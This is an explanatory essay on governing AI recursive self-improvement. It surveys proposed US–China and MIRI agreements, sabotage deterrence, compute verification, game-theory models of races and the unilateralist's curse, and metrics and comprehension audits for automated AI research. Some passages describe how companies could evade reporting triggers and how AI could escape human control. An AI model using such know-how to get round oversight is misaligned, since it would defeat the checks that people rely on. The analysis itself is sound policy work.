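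MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to halt the development of more advanced AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition whose members would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous kinds of research. The draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. People could continue using existing AI. Because the agreement covers research as well as training, it would address recursive self-improvement (RSI) more directly than a limit on computing power alone. But governments would have to police what scientists study, which is much harder to check than chip ownership.

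| Design | Who decides | Whom it binds | What triggers action | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement, building on IFP's proposals | The two governments | Developers in both countries | Automated research crosses an agreed risk threshold | No published terms |
| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Member governments and their companies | Companies in member countries, while chip controls hold back others | Progress exceeds an agreed rate, not yet specified | Safety work catches up with capabilities |
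| Plan A | The United States and China | Almost everyone who owns advanced AI chips | The ceiling applies from the start | Both governments raise the ceiling together |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | Coalition members | A training run exceeds a fixed size, or research falls in a banned category | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |

The last column matters as much as the others. Under Plan A, either government could block any increase in the ceiling. That is a safeguard if the other government is reckless, but it also gives each a veto over technology that the rest of the world may want. MIRI's condition is stricter, and people who disagree about the danger would also disagree about whether anyone had met it.

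### The Beijing red line

Scientists from China and the West agreed on a rule about AI self-improvement in March 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers, produced a statement in Beijing. Its signers included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. One of its red lines would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". The rule also covers an AI that builds new systems at least as capable as itself.

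The words "and assistance" make the rule stricter. If approval were enough, a company could automate everything and have an employee click a button before each training run. Requiring assistance means people must do part of the work, which rules out full RSI even with approval. But the statement does not specify how much assistance is enough, or whether the person who approves must answer to anyone outside the company.

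The red line binds no government or company, but it shows that leading Chinese and Western scientists could agree on wording about this danger. Governments would have to turn that wording into a test that an inspector could apply. They would also need to act early. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that automated research could produce dangerous capabilities too fast for governments to recognize the threats in time to coordinate.

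### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way for rival states to restrain each other without a formal agreement. They argued that a state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centers. If every major power expected this, none would try to gain dominance. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

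Sabotaging a rival's data centers requires far less trust than a treaty, and the means to do it already exist. But it leaves the decision to whichever government feels threatened. That government would not have to consult the public, hear the accused country's explanation or say what would end the threat. If it mistook an ordinary research program for a bid for dominance, it could start a war.

RSI is particularly hard to target because it can happen in existing data centers, with no new construction for a satellite to photograph. To know when to strike, a rival would have to learn whether a model was designing its successor or serving customers. Treaty inspectors would need the same information, but a spy has to get it without the operator's cooperation. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize that secrecy is dangerous and recommend that rivals let each other see more of what their data centers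 are doing.

Threats can also support an agreement. In Plan A, each country would place some of its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the deal would risk losing the machines it needed to benefit from cheating. The same authors prefer this deal to their Plan B, in which, according to the consulting firm TIMEWELL, the United States sabotages China's AI development.

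### How countries could check on each other

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, it starts with computing power, because code and ideas are easy to copy and hide. A United Nations (2025) brief points out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing, and that the machines fill large buildings. The computing used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade, a million-fold increase.

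Inspectors would first count the chips. Manufacturers know how many they make, and sellers know who bought them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten. Satellites and infrared sensors could then find large data centers, some of which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites.

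Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. IFP describes several methods, none of them mature:

- Meters record a data center's power use, which can indicate what type of work the machines are doing.
- Secure hardware in the chips produces evidence of how their owners use them.
- An automated system reruns a small sample of the work and checks that the result matches what the operator declared.
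- An AI inspector that both sides trust reads confidential records, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

If the United States and China adopted Amodei's 90-day waiting period, power meters might distinguish a huge training run from ordinary use. But they could not show whether a model was writing code for its successor or for a bank, because both tasks generate text and differ only in purpose. Reinforcement learning would also be hard to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it consists of having a model attempt tasks. A ban on training runs above a certain size would therefore be easier to check than a waiting period for research, even though the waiting period sounds milder.

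To check the purpose of AI work, inspectors would need to see samples of it, but the work contains company secrets and may contain military ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, proposes putting special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center whose equipment both sides have checked. That center could analyze confidential records without either government having to trust the other's machines. Inspectors would also need a full register of chips, the right to visit undeclared sites, and ways to hear from whistleblowers and interview staff.

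The Oxford report, which makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that countries could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander puts the time needed for Plan A's monitoring at one to two years. IFP cautions that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. It proposes a public-private consortium, a pilot data center built for verification, and a contest with prizes for teams that break a mock agreement undetected. Without better verification tools, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or shut data centers down, so "pacing" AI could in practice mean pausing it.

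### What cheating could achieve

The chips that inspectors miss are the main weakness of any deal. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. That seems inconsistent with IFP's estimate that training becomes at least ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, in less than two years, 1.5% of the chips could do as much training as the whole stock could at the start.

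The two figures can both be right if the agreement itself slows the search for better methods. Researchers find efficient algorithms partly by running many experiments, and a secret project with few chips could run few of them. But this reasoning fails if the agreement permits open research that keeps producing improvements a cheater can copy. A treaty that limited chips but not algorithms would then quickly become ineffective. MIRI's proposed ban on dangerous research is meant to prevent this, but it would require much wider controls on science.

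A government might also reasonably accept the risk of a small violation, while continuing to look for one, if a hidden project could gain only a few months on a rival with 50 times as many chips. It would be much less willing to accept that risk once AI could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping took the first steps at a summit in Washington in late September 2026. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The two are nearly identical, though the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council uses "AI".

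Neither text limits what a company may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI up to China. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). An exchange about testing before release might not cover a model that a company never releases.

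The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Each government can currently interpret that phrase as it likes, but if the two wrote it into an agreement and defined it, it could cover full RSI.

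The incident channel could help even without limits. If an American company's agents attacked Chinese networks, Washington could explain that the attack was an accident before Beijing retaliated. But the channel may be least reliable in a crisis. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

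### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials endorse international governance of AI but object to Amodei's version. Two days after he published his September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The head of China's Ministry of State Security was less combative, calling for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

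China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in 2023, holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and supports creating an international institution under the United Nations. These principles suit China, which is behind in AI and subject to export controls, but they also appeal to many governments outside its rivalry with the United States.

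Official statements show that Beijing is willing to talk, but not that it would accept a limit on self-improving AI, let alone American inspectors in its data centers. The immediate obstacle is American restrictions on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier AI requires. Bessent said in November that the restrictions would continue.

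The AI Futures Project thinks China might still agree, because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would refuse for this very reason. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, while a deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better sensors cannot resolve this disagreement about who should be ahead. Friedman's objection would be weaker if American leaders came to fear their own systems more than China's, but Trump's remarks suggest they have not.

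### Sharing control with authoritarian governments

Americans have good reason to dislike giving the Chinese Communist Party a say over their companies. Chinese inspectors could learn trade secrets, and two governments that jointly controlled every advanced chip could deny computing power to their critics. A coalition of democracies would avoid both problems. Its members could also agree more easily, since they trust one another and already control most of the equipment needed to make advanced chips.

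The coalition's weakness is that it would slow down only its own members. On IFP's estimate of the American lead, it could delay by about eight months before China caught up. Tighter chip controls might extend the lead, which is why Amodei insists on them, but they also make later Chinese cooperation less likely. The Chinese government already has authority over Chinese developers, and refusing a deal would not change that. A treaty would give the United States influence over Chinese AI in exchange for Chinese influence over American AI.

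How much each side gave up would depend on the terms. A shared limit on capability would let Beijing veto a more powerful American model, but it would not have to let Beijing decide what existing models may output or who may use them. A deal that also covered those decisions would be much harder for a democracy to defend.

### Great powers deciding for everyone

The United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people. In Plan A, other countries eventually join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They accept the rules in return for access to AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. He admits their participation is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI alone. Not needing them makes the deal easier to reach and gives them little power to change it.

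The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organization, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's coalition, arguing that if the coalition's authority comes from democratic legitimacy, writing rules that other countries cannot help shape weakens that authority. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal with AI. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a data center or stop a training run, but the panel could give smaller countries an assessment of recursive self-improvement that did not come from the US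 government, the Chinese government or a developer.

Smaller countries have some leverage because inspectors would need their governments' cooperation. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes machines that are essential to chip factories. IFP notes that American and Chinese developers use large amounts of computing power in third countries, and the White House says that China's Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

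### Delay

An agreement might take too long to negotiate. Alexander estimates that if governments began serious work on Plan A's monitoring in January 2027, it would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. By then, if Jack Clark's forecast is right, a model may already have trained its successor. The two governments could shorten the wait by starting with cruder measures, such as declaring their largest data centers or halting the biggest training runs, and replacing them as the technology improves. The cruder measures would be easier to check but would stop more harmless work.

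An agreement could also last too long, or collapse before it served its purpose. Each year it delayed useful AI, people could die whom faster research might have saved. Supporters of Plan A answer that progress under its ceiling would still be much faster than today's. They also want to finish the work within a decade or two, because arms-control agreements tend to break down and cheaper computing will eventually make cheating too easy.

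### Effective and democratic agreements

An agreement is effective if it binds everyone able to build the dangerous system and lets each party check on the others. It is democratic if the people who must live with it have had a real say, directly or through representatives they can remove. An agreement can have one of these qualities without the other. Trump and Xi could make a very effective agreement in private, with no say for most of the people it affected. The General Assembly could adopt a resolution with nearly every country's support and be unable to enforce it. Even that vote would be only partly democratic, because each government has one vote regardless of its population, and many governments never face a free election.

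How the United States joined an international agreement would affect both the public's say in the decision and how long the agreement was likely to last. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Senators would have to debate the terms in public, and a later president would find the treaty harder to abandon. A president could instead make an executive agreement without a Senate vote. That could take only weeks, but Americans would have less say over the decision, and China would have less reason to expect the next president to keep the agreement.

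## Why separate deciders may start too early

Whoever decides whether to let full recursive self-improvement begin will have to weigh large benefits against a chance of disaster. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of such choices, in which several parties can each start a dangerous process and decide independently whether to do so. In many of these models, somebody starts too early even though nobody is careless or malicious. The numbers in the models are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

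### Unequal stakes

Suppose starting leads to disaster with probability p. The decider gains B if all goes well and loses L if it doesn't. The expected gain is (1 − p) × B and the expected loss is p × L, so starting is worthwhile for the decider when p is below B/(B + L).

Suppose a company could gain 10 by letting its AI improve itself, but a disaster would cost it 10, which is everything it owns. Starting is worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster is below 50%. The world as a whole might gain 100, because customers and patients benefit too, but it might lose 10,000, because a disaster would destroy far more than one company. Starting is therefore worthwhile for the world only if the chance is below 100/10,100, or about 1%. Between those two thresholds, the company can expect to gain by starting even though the world can expect to lose. At a 10% chance of disaster, for example,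 the company's expected gain is 8 and the world's expected loss is 910.

The company can make this choice even if it is honest and well informed about the risk. The law normally narrows the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company that owns 10 cannot pay 10,000, and after a bad enough disaster there would be no courts left to hear a claim. A founder who would expect to die with everyone else in such a disaster has more to lose than an ordinary shareholder, but also more to gain than almost anyone.

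A government that considers only its own citizens has a milder version of the same problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two players racing to build advanced AI with a planner who cares about both of them. The planner weighs both players' losses from a catastrophe, while each player weighs only its own, so the planner waits for better odds than either player would.

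### How much risk the benefits could justify

The world's stakes of 100 and 10,000 are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to work out the ratio from the value people put on their own lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and calculates the largest risk that a planner who cared about everybody's welfare should accept.

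The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's welfare, the planner should accept a risk of up to 35%. Under two other common assumptions, in which extra money loses its value faster, the limit falls to 4.9% or 1.9%. Jones's limit equals B/(B + L), so the loss is about 19 times the gain at 4.9% and about 52 times at 1.9%. In these two cases, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%, because both assumptions cap how much money can add to a person's welfare.

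Longer lives change the result much more than money does. If AI also halved the death rate, the two cautious limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. In one case with infinite wealth and very little discounting, the limit is 0.9% if AI does not lengthen lives and 91% if it does. The 1% threshold for the world is therefore at the strict end of the limits Jones finds.

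With a range that wide, no expert can determine the right limit from the data alone. Somebody has to judge how to compare income, length of life and the interests of people not yet born. Jones also points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because they have more to gain from higher consumption. An international body that represented the world's poor might therefore be less cautious than a rich country's legislature.

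The 2023 model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. After allowing for the possibility that safety spending achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. If safety work is anything like that valuable, comparing "start now" only with "never start" makes starting now look better than it is.

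### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every actor cares about the whole world and uses the right threshold, they can still start too early, because each of them may misjudge the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so earlier, but it took only one who thought that a few rabbits would do little harm.

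Suppose five actors independently consider a project that would be a mistake, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one starts the project is 41%. With ten actors, it would be 65%. If the five voted and accepted the majority's decision, the project would start only if at least three made the same mistake, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening.

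When each actor can decide separately to start AI self-improvement, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The average of many honest estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest tends to be too high, and this error grows as the group grows. Auctions have the same problem, since the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value often wins.

Vetoes produce the opposite error, which is blocking good projects. Suppose five actors independently judge a good project, each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any of them can block it. The chance that it gets blocked is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. Under majority rule, the chance of wrongly blocking the project is again about 0.9%.

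Giving every actor a veto can be better than majority rule. With a veto, a wrong start requires all five actors to err together, which happens once in 100,000 cases. If good and bad projects are equally common, the veto is better when a wrong start does more than about 47 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. It would therefore be better if the loss from a bad project were 100 times the gain from a good one, but not if it were only 19 times. This calculation treats a refusal as final, but the actors could usually vote again the next year. If they do, the case for the veto is stronger.

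An actor can also correct for the curse without a vote, by asking whether the project would still look good if everyone else had judged it bad. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a simple case, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate of the project's value is above zero, but each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error. But an actor has to know roughly how many others could start the project, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to believe that its own estimate is the accurate one.

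The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them, and that it is unclear whether more conformity would have made the past better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes this admission. But people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. More importantly, most failed mavericks did damage that others could contain, so their record is weak evidence about a mistake that people might not survive.

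### Conitzer's game

In the models so far, each actor ignores what the others are likely to do. In practice, a company or government will ask whether a rival is about to start anyway. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, reduces this to a game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Two players each choose whether to start RSI. Each player gets a benefit of 1 from starting RSI and no benefit from the rival's. Each RSI process also does expected damage r to both players. The table shows what one player receives.

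| | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Damage adds up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Damage adds up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Damage does not add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. At r = 1/4, both players start and are better off. At r = 3/4, each still gains 1/4 by starting, so both start and end up with −1/2, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, as in the earlier example of two countries racing. At r = 3/2, a player loses by starting, so neither starts.

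The last row assumes that a second process adds no danger. That would be true if RSI either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. A player who expects the rival to hold back should also hold back, and get 0 rather than −1/2. A player who expects the rival to start should start too, because the danger exists anyway and starting brings the benefit. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing its choice alone.

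A player unsure whether its rival will start can compare the average value of each choice. Starting gives −1/2 whatever the rival does. Holding back gives 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if the rival starts, so its average value is −3/2 times the chance that the rival starts. Starting is better once that chance exceeds one third. For any r above 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/r. At r = 10 it is 90%, so a player facing a greater danger has to be surer that its rival will start before starting is the better choice. But a player certain that its rival would start would still start too, however large r was.

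Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. If the second process added half as much damage as the first, the tipping point at r = 3/2 would rise from one third to two thirds. An agreement to prevent a race needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma but mainly reassurance in the last game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is closer to the latter, which it calls a trust dilemma.

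*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a model in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of doom exceeds a threshold of the form B/(B + L), where B is the gain from winning and L is the harm of doom. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. So two governments that take their citizens' possible losses seriously could have a stable truce at a level of risk where two companies that weigh the gain and the harm equally would still race.

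Conitzer compares the last game to two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one neighbor's candles are enough to burn it down. He finds it odd that both would end up lighting candles, and suggests that habit explains it. They used to light tiny candles without any harm, and when the shops began to sell only large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting candles. AI developers are likewise used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous systems.

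Fear of disaster can make the race worse. *Strategic Preemption* finds that a player that believes its own system would be safer than its rival's will start sooner the worse it thinks a disaster would be. This is a formal version of the argument that careful companies should stay at the frontier. If both players believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

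Players who can watch each other and change course do better than players who choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Whenever the leader's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the firms race. At moderate risk, either racing or pacing can last, and at high risk only pacing can, even without government involvement. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, as they can when they deploy AI internally, because a firm that speeds up can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

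Trust matters as well as visibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by the same economists, each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, the firms race until there is a disaster, although both would rather stop together. Having more firms also makes things worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

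### Where the models fail

The 41% figure assumes that the five actors make their mistakes independently. Frontier developers use similar training methods and safety tests, so one flaw could mislead all of them. If the whole 10% came from such a flaw, the chance of a wrong start would be 10% whether the actors decided alone, voted or held vetoes. If half of each actor's 10% came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance that at least one would wrongly start would be about 27.5%. Majority rule would reduce that to about 5%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Companies that would all profit from starting also share a reason to underestimate the danger, so a vote among them would need correction by people who have no such interest.

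Nobody knows p. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data in which 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of control at 10% or more. These figures concern advanced AI in general, not a decision to let one model build its successor. In October, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which RSI would make sense. The members' proposals ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and he concluded that they were imagining different futures.

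This uncertainty weakens the argument about unequal stakes less than it weakens the others. At any probability between 1% and 50%, the example company and the example world would reach opposite decisions, and the survey medians are well inside that range. The uncertainty matters more in Conitzer's game, where the value of r determines which game the players are in. Two governments that disagree about r may each misjudge what the other is likely to do.

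Comparing B and L can leave out the harm done by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. When he adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

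The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, and he says in an online introduction to the paper that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position he sees in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances. But even a critic who rejects Bostrom's numbers has to accept that a joint body could wait too long, and that an 80-year-old has less time to wait than a child.

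Delay reduces the risk only if people use the time for safety research that works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of each month that a powerful model is in use from the danger of each step to a stronger one. He points out that without such research, going more slowly adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. In his main scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's guesses, a period of safety research before development resumes cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but nobody has measured how productive such research is. With the stakes used earlier, the company would hold back at 75% and start at 8%, while the world should refuse at both.

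All these models also assume that somebody starts RSI at a single moment. Conitzer calls his button a convenient abstraction, and developers may reach full RSI through a long series of upgrades that each look harmless. Suppose each upgrade carries a 0.5% risk. Somebody who compares that risk with the whole benefit of RSI will approve every upgrade, since 0.5% is below the world's 1% threshold. But 50 such upgrades carry a combined risk of about 22%. Conitzer proposes defining a red line in advance to create a sharp decision. The line would have to limit the total risk, or the benefit each upgrade adds would have to justify its own risk.

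### Joint decisions without democracy

Replacing several decisions with one removes the unilateralist's curse, whoever makes that decision. Bostrom and colleagues observe that letting the tallest actor decide would work. With five actors, this would reduce the chance of a wrong start from 41% to 10%. A vote among five chief executives would reduce it to 0.9% without consulting the public. A national law may only move the problem to the level of countries, because if each country decides for itself, the most optimistic one decides for the rest.

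The five executives could still agree unanimously to start when the risk is 30%, because each would apply a company's threshold. To correct for unequal stakes, the decider has to count everyone's losses. A well-meaning dictator might do that, while an elected legislature might not, because most of the people at risk cannot vote in its elections. To prevent a race, each side must be confident that the other will hold back, and two presidents could arrange that in private. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can help in some conditions, even though a monopoly is not democratic.

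Some reasons to let more people vote come from the models themselves. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to start a project leaves out everyone who never acquired the means because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would exclude every researcher who stayed away because of the danger. Including them would make the estimate of the risk less biased, but a panel of independent scientists could reduce that bias as well as an electorate could.

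A panel of scientists would have a much weaker claim to choose B and L. The models take both as given, although Jones's results show how much both depend on what people value. Somebody has to decide how much risk to everyone's life is worth taking for a longer or richer life, and the case for democracy rests on who is entitled to make that judgment for other people.

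## Whether a public body could see enough and act in time

Even a public body with the right to make that judgment would need to know what is happening inside the companies soon enough to act. The companies' released models are a poor guide. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

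In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures, but each company chooses what to measure and could stop publishing at any time. Chan and colleagues add that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

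Taking RAND's gaps together with the reporting that Chan and colleagues propose, a regulator would need to know:

- what share of research contributions AI produces, and how closely people supervise it
- how research spending divides among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI researchers
- how quickly training methods are becoming more efficient
- which high-stakes research decisions involve AI, and who oversees it
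- how the company decides to widen a model's internal use
- what has gone wrong with internal systems

A case from August 2026 shows why a company's public account is not enough. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Even such a small difference from 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

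### Possible triggers

A rule needs a trigger, a measurable event that brings it into effect. Some AI researchers doubt that anyone can write a good one for automated research, and each of the main candidates has serious faults.

The share of research that AI leads is the easiest measure to explain. Anthropic's figure for August was 26%, on a scale devised by Epoch AI. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. But on the same scale, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. A 50% trigger would therefore have been far off if it counted only work that AI led, but long past if it also counted collaboration. A company could stay under the limit by splitting one AI-led project into many small tasks and having an employee start each one. The measure could also miss the danger if AI led only a tenth of the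 work but that tenth included the most important decisions.

Counting code instead of tasks doesn't help much, because code volume overstates the gain in research. Economic models used by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, still imply that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and concise as the old.

A trigger based on how much progress has sped up would come closest to measuring what people fear. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was a factor of 1.9, but that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. A company that wanted to avoid a trigger at 2 could argue for the analysis that gave the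 lowest number, or delay testing its newest model. The trigger would also come late, because by the time a year of test scores shows a doubling, the company has had a year of faster progress.

Staff productivity might give earlier warning, but there is no agreed way to convert it into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require productivity gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research interprets this as speeding up each researcher's work roughly 40-fold, while its own guess is that fivefold would be enough. People are also unreliable judges of their own gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

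The usual remedy, an experiment in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it, is getting harder to run. When METR (2026) offered software developers $50 an hour to take part in such a study, more of them than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The study was losing the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains.

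A company can count the computing power used for AI-directed experiments from its own records. But a limit on that computing power would be easy to evade, because a researcher can formally launch an experiment that a model designed. A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved and each chip did more useful research. It would be least effective against a large improvement that AI found through many small experiments that used little computing power, which a regulator might most want to catch.

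The last candidate is the loss of human understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee describing days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". It also examines code changes at 224 organizations that work on open-source AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had left on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were common. On changes with no detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Fewer comments might only mean cleaner code, so the paper treats such measures as a reason to look closer and proposes testing understanding directly.

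### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit is an oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of AI research. Outside experts, embedded in the company for months, choose important work to examine, such as a change to the training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. They pick some cases at random and others that, judging by the records, nobody checked carefully. The team gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch, then answers questions for up to about 90 minutes. Its members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or to answer for them.

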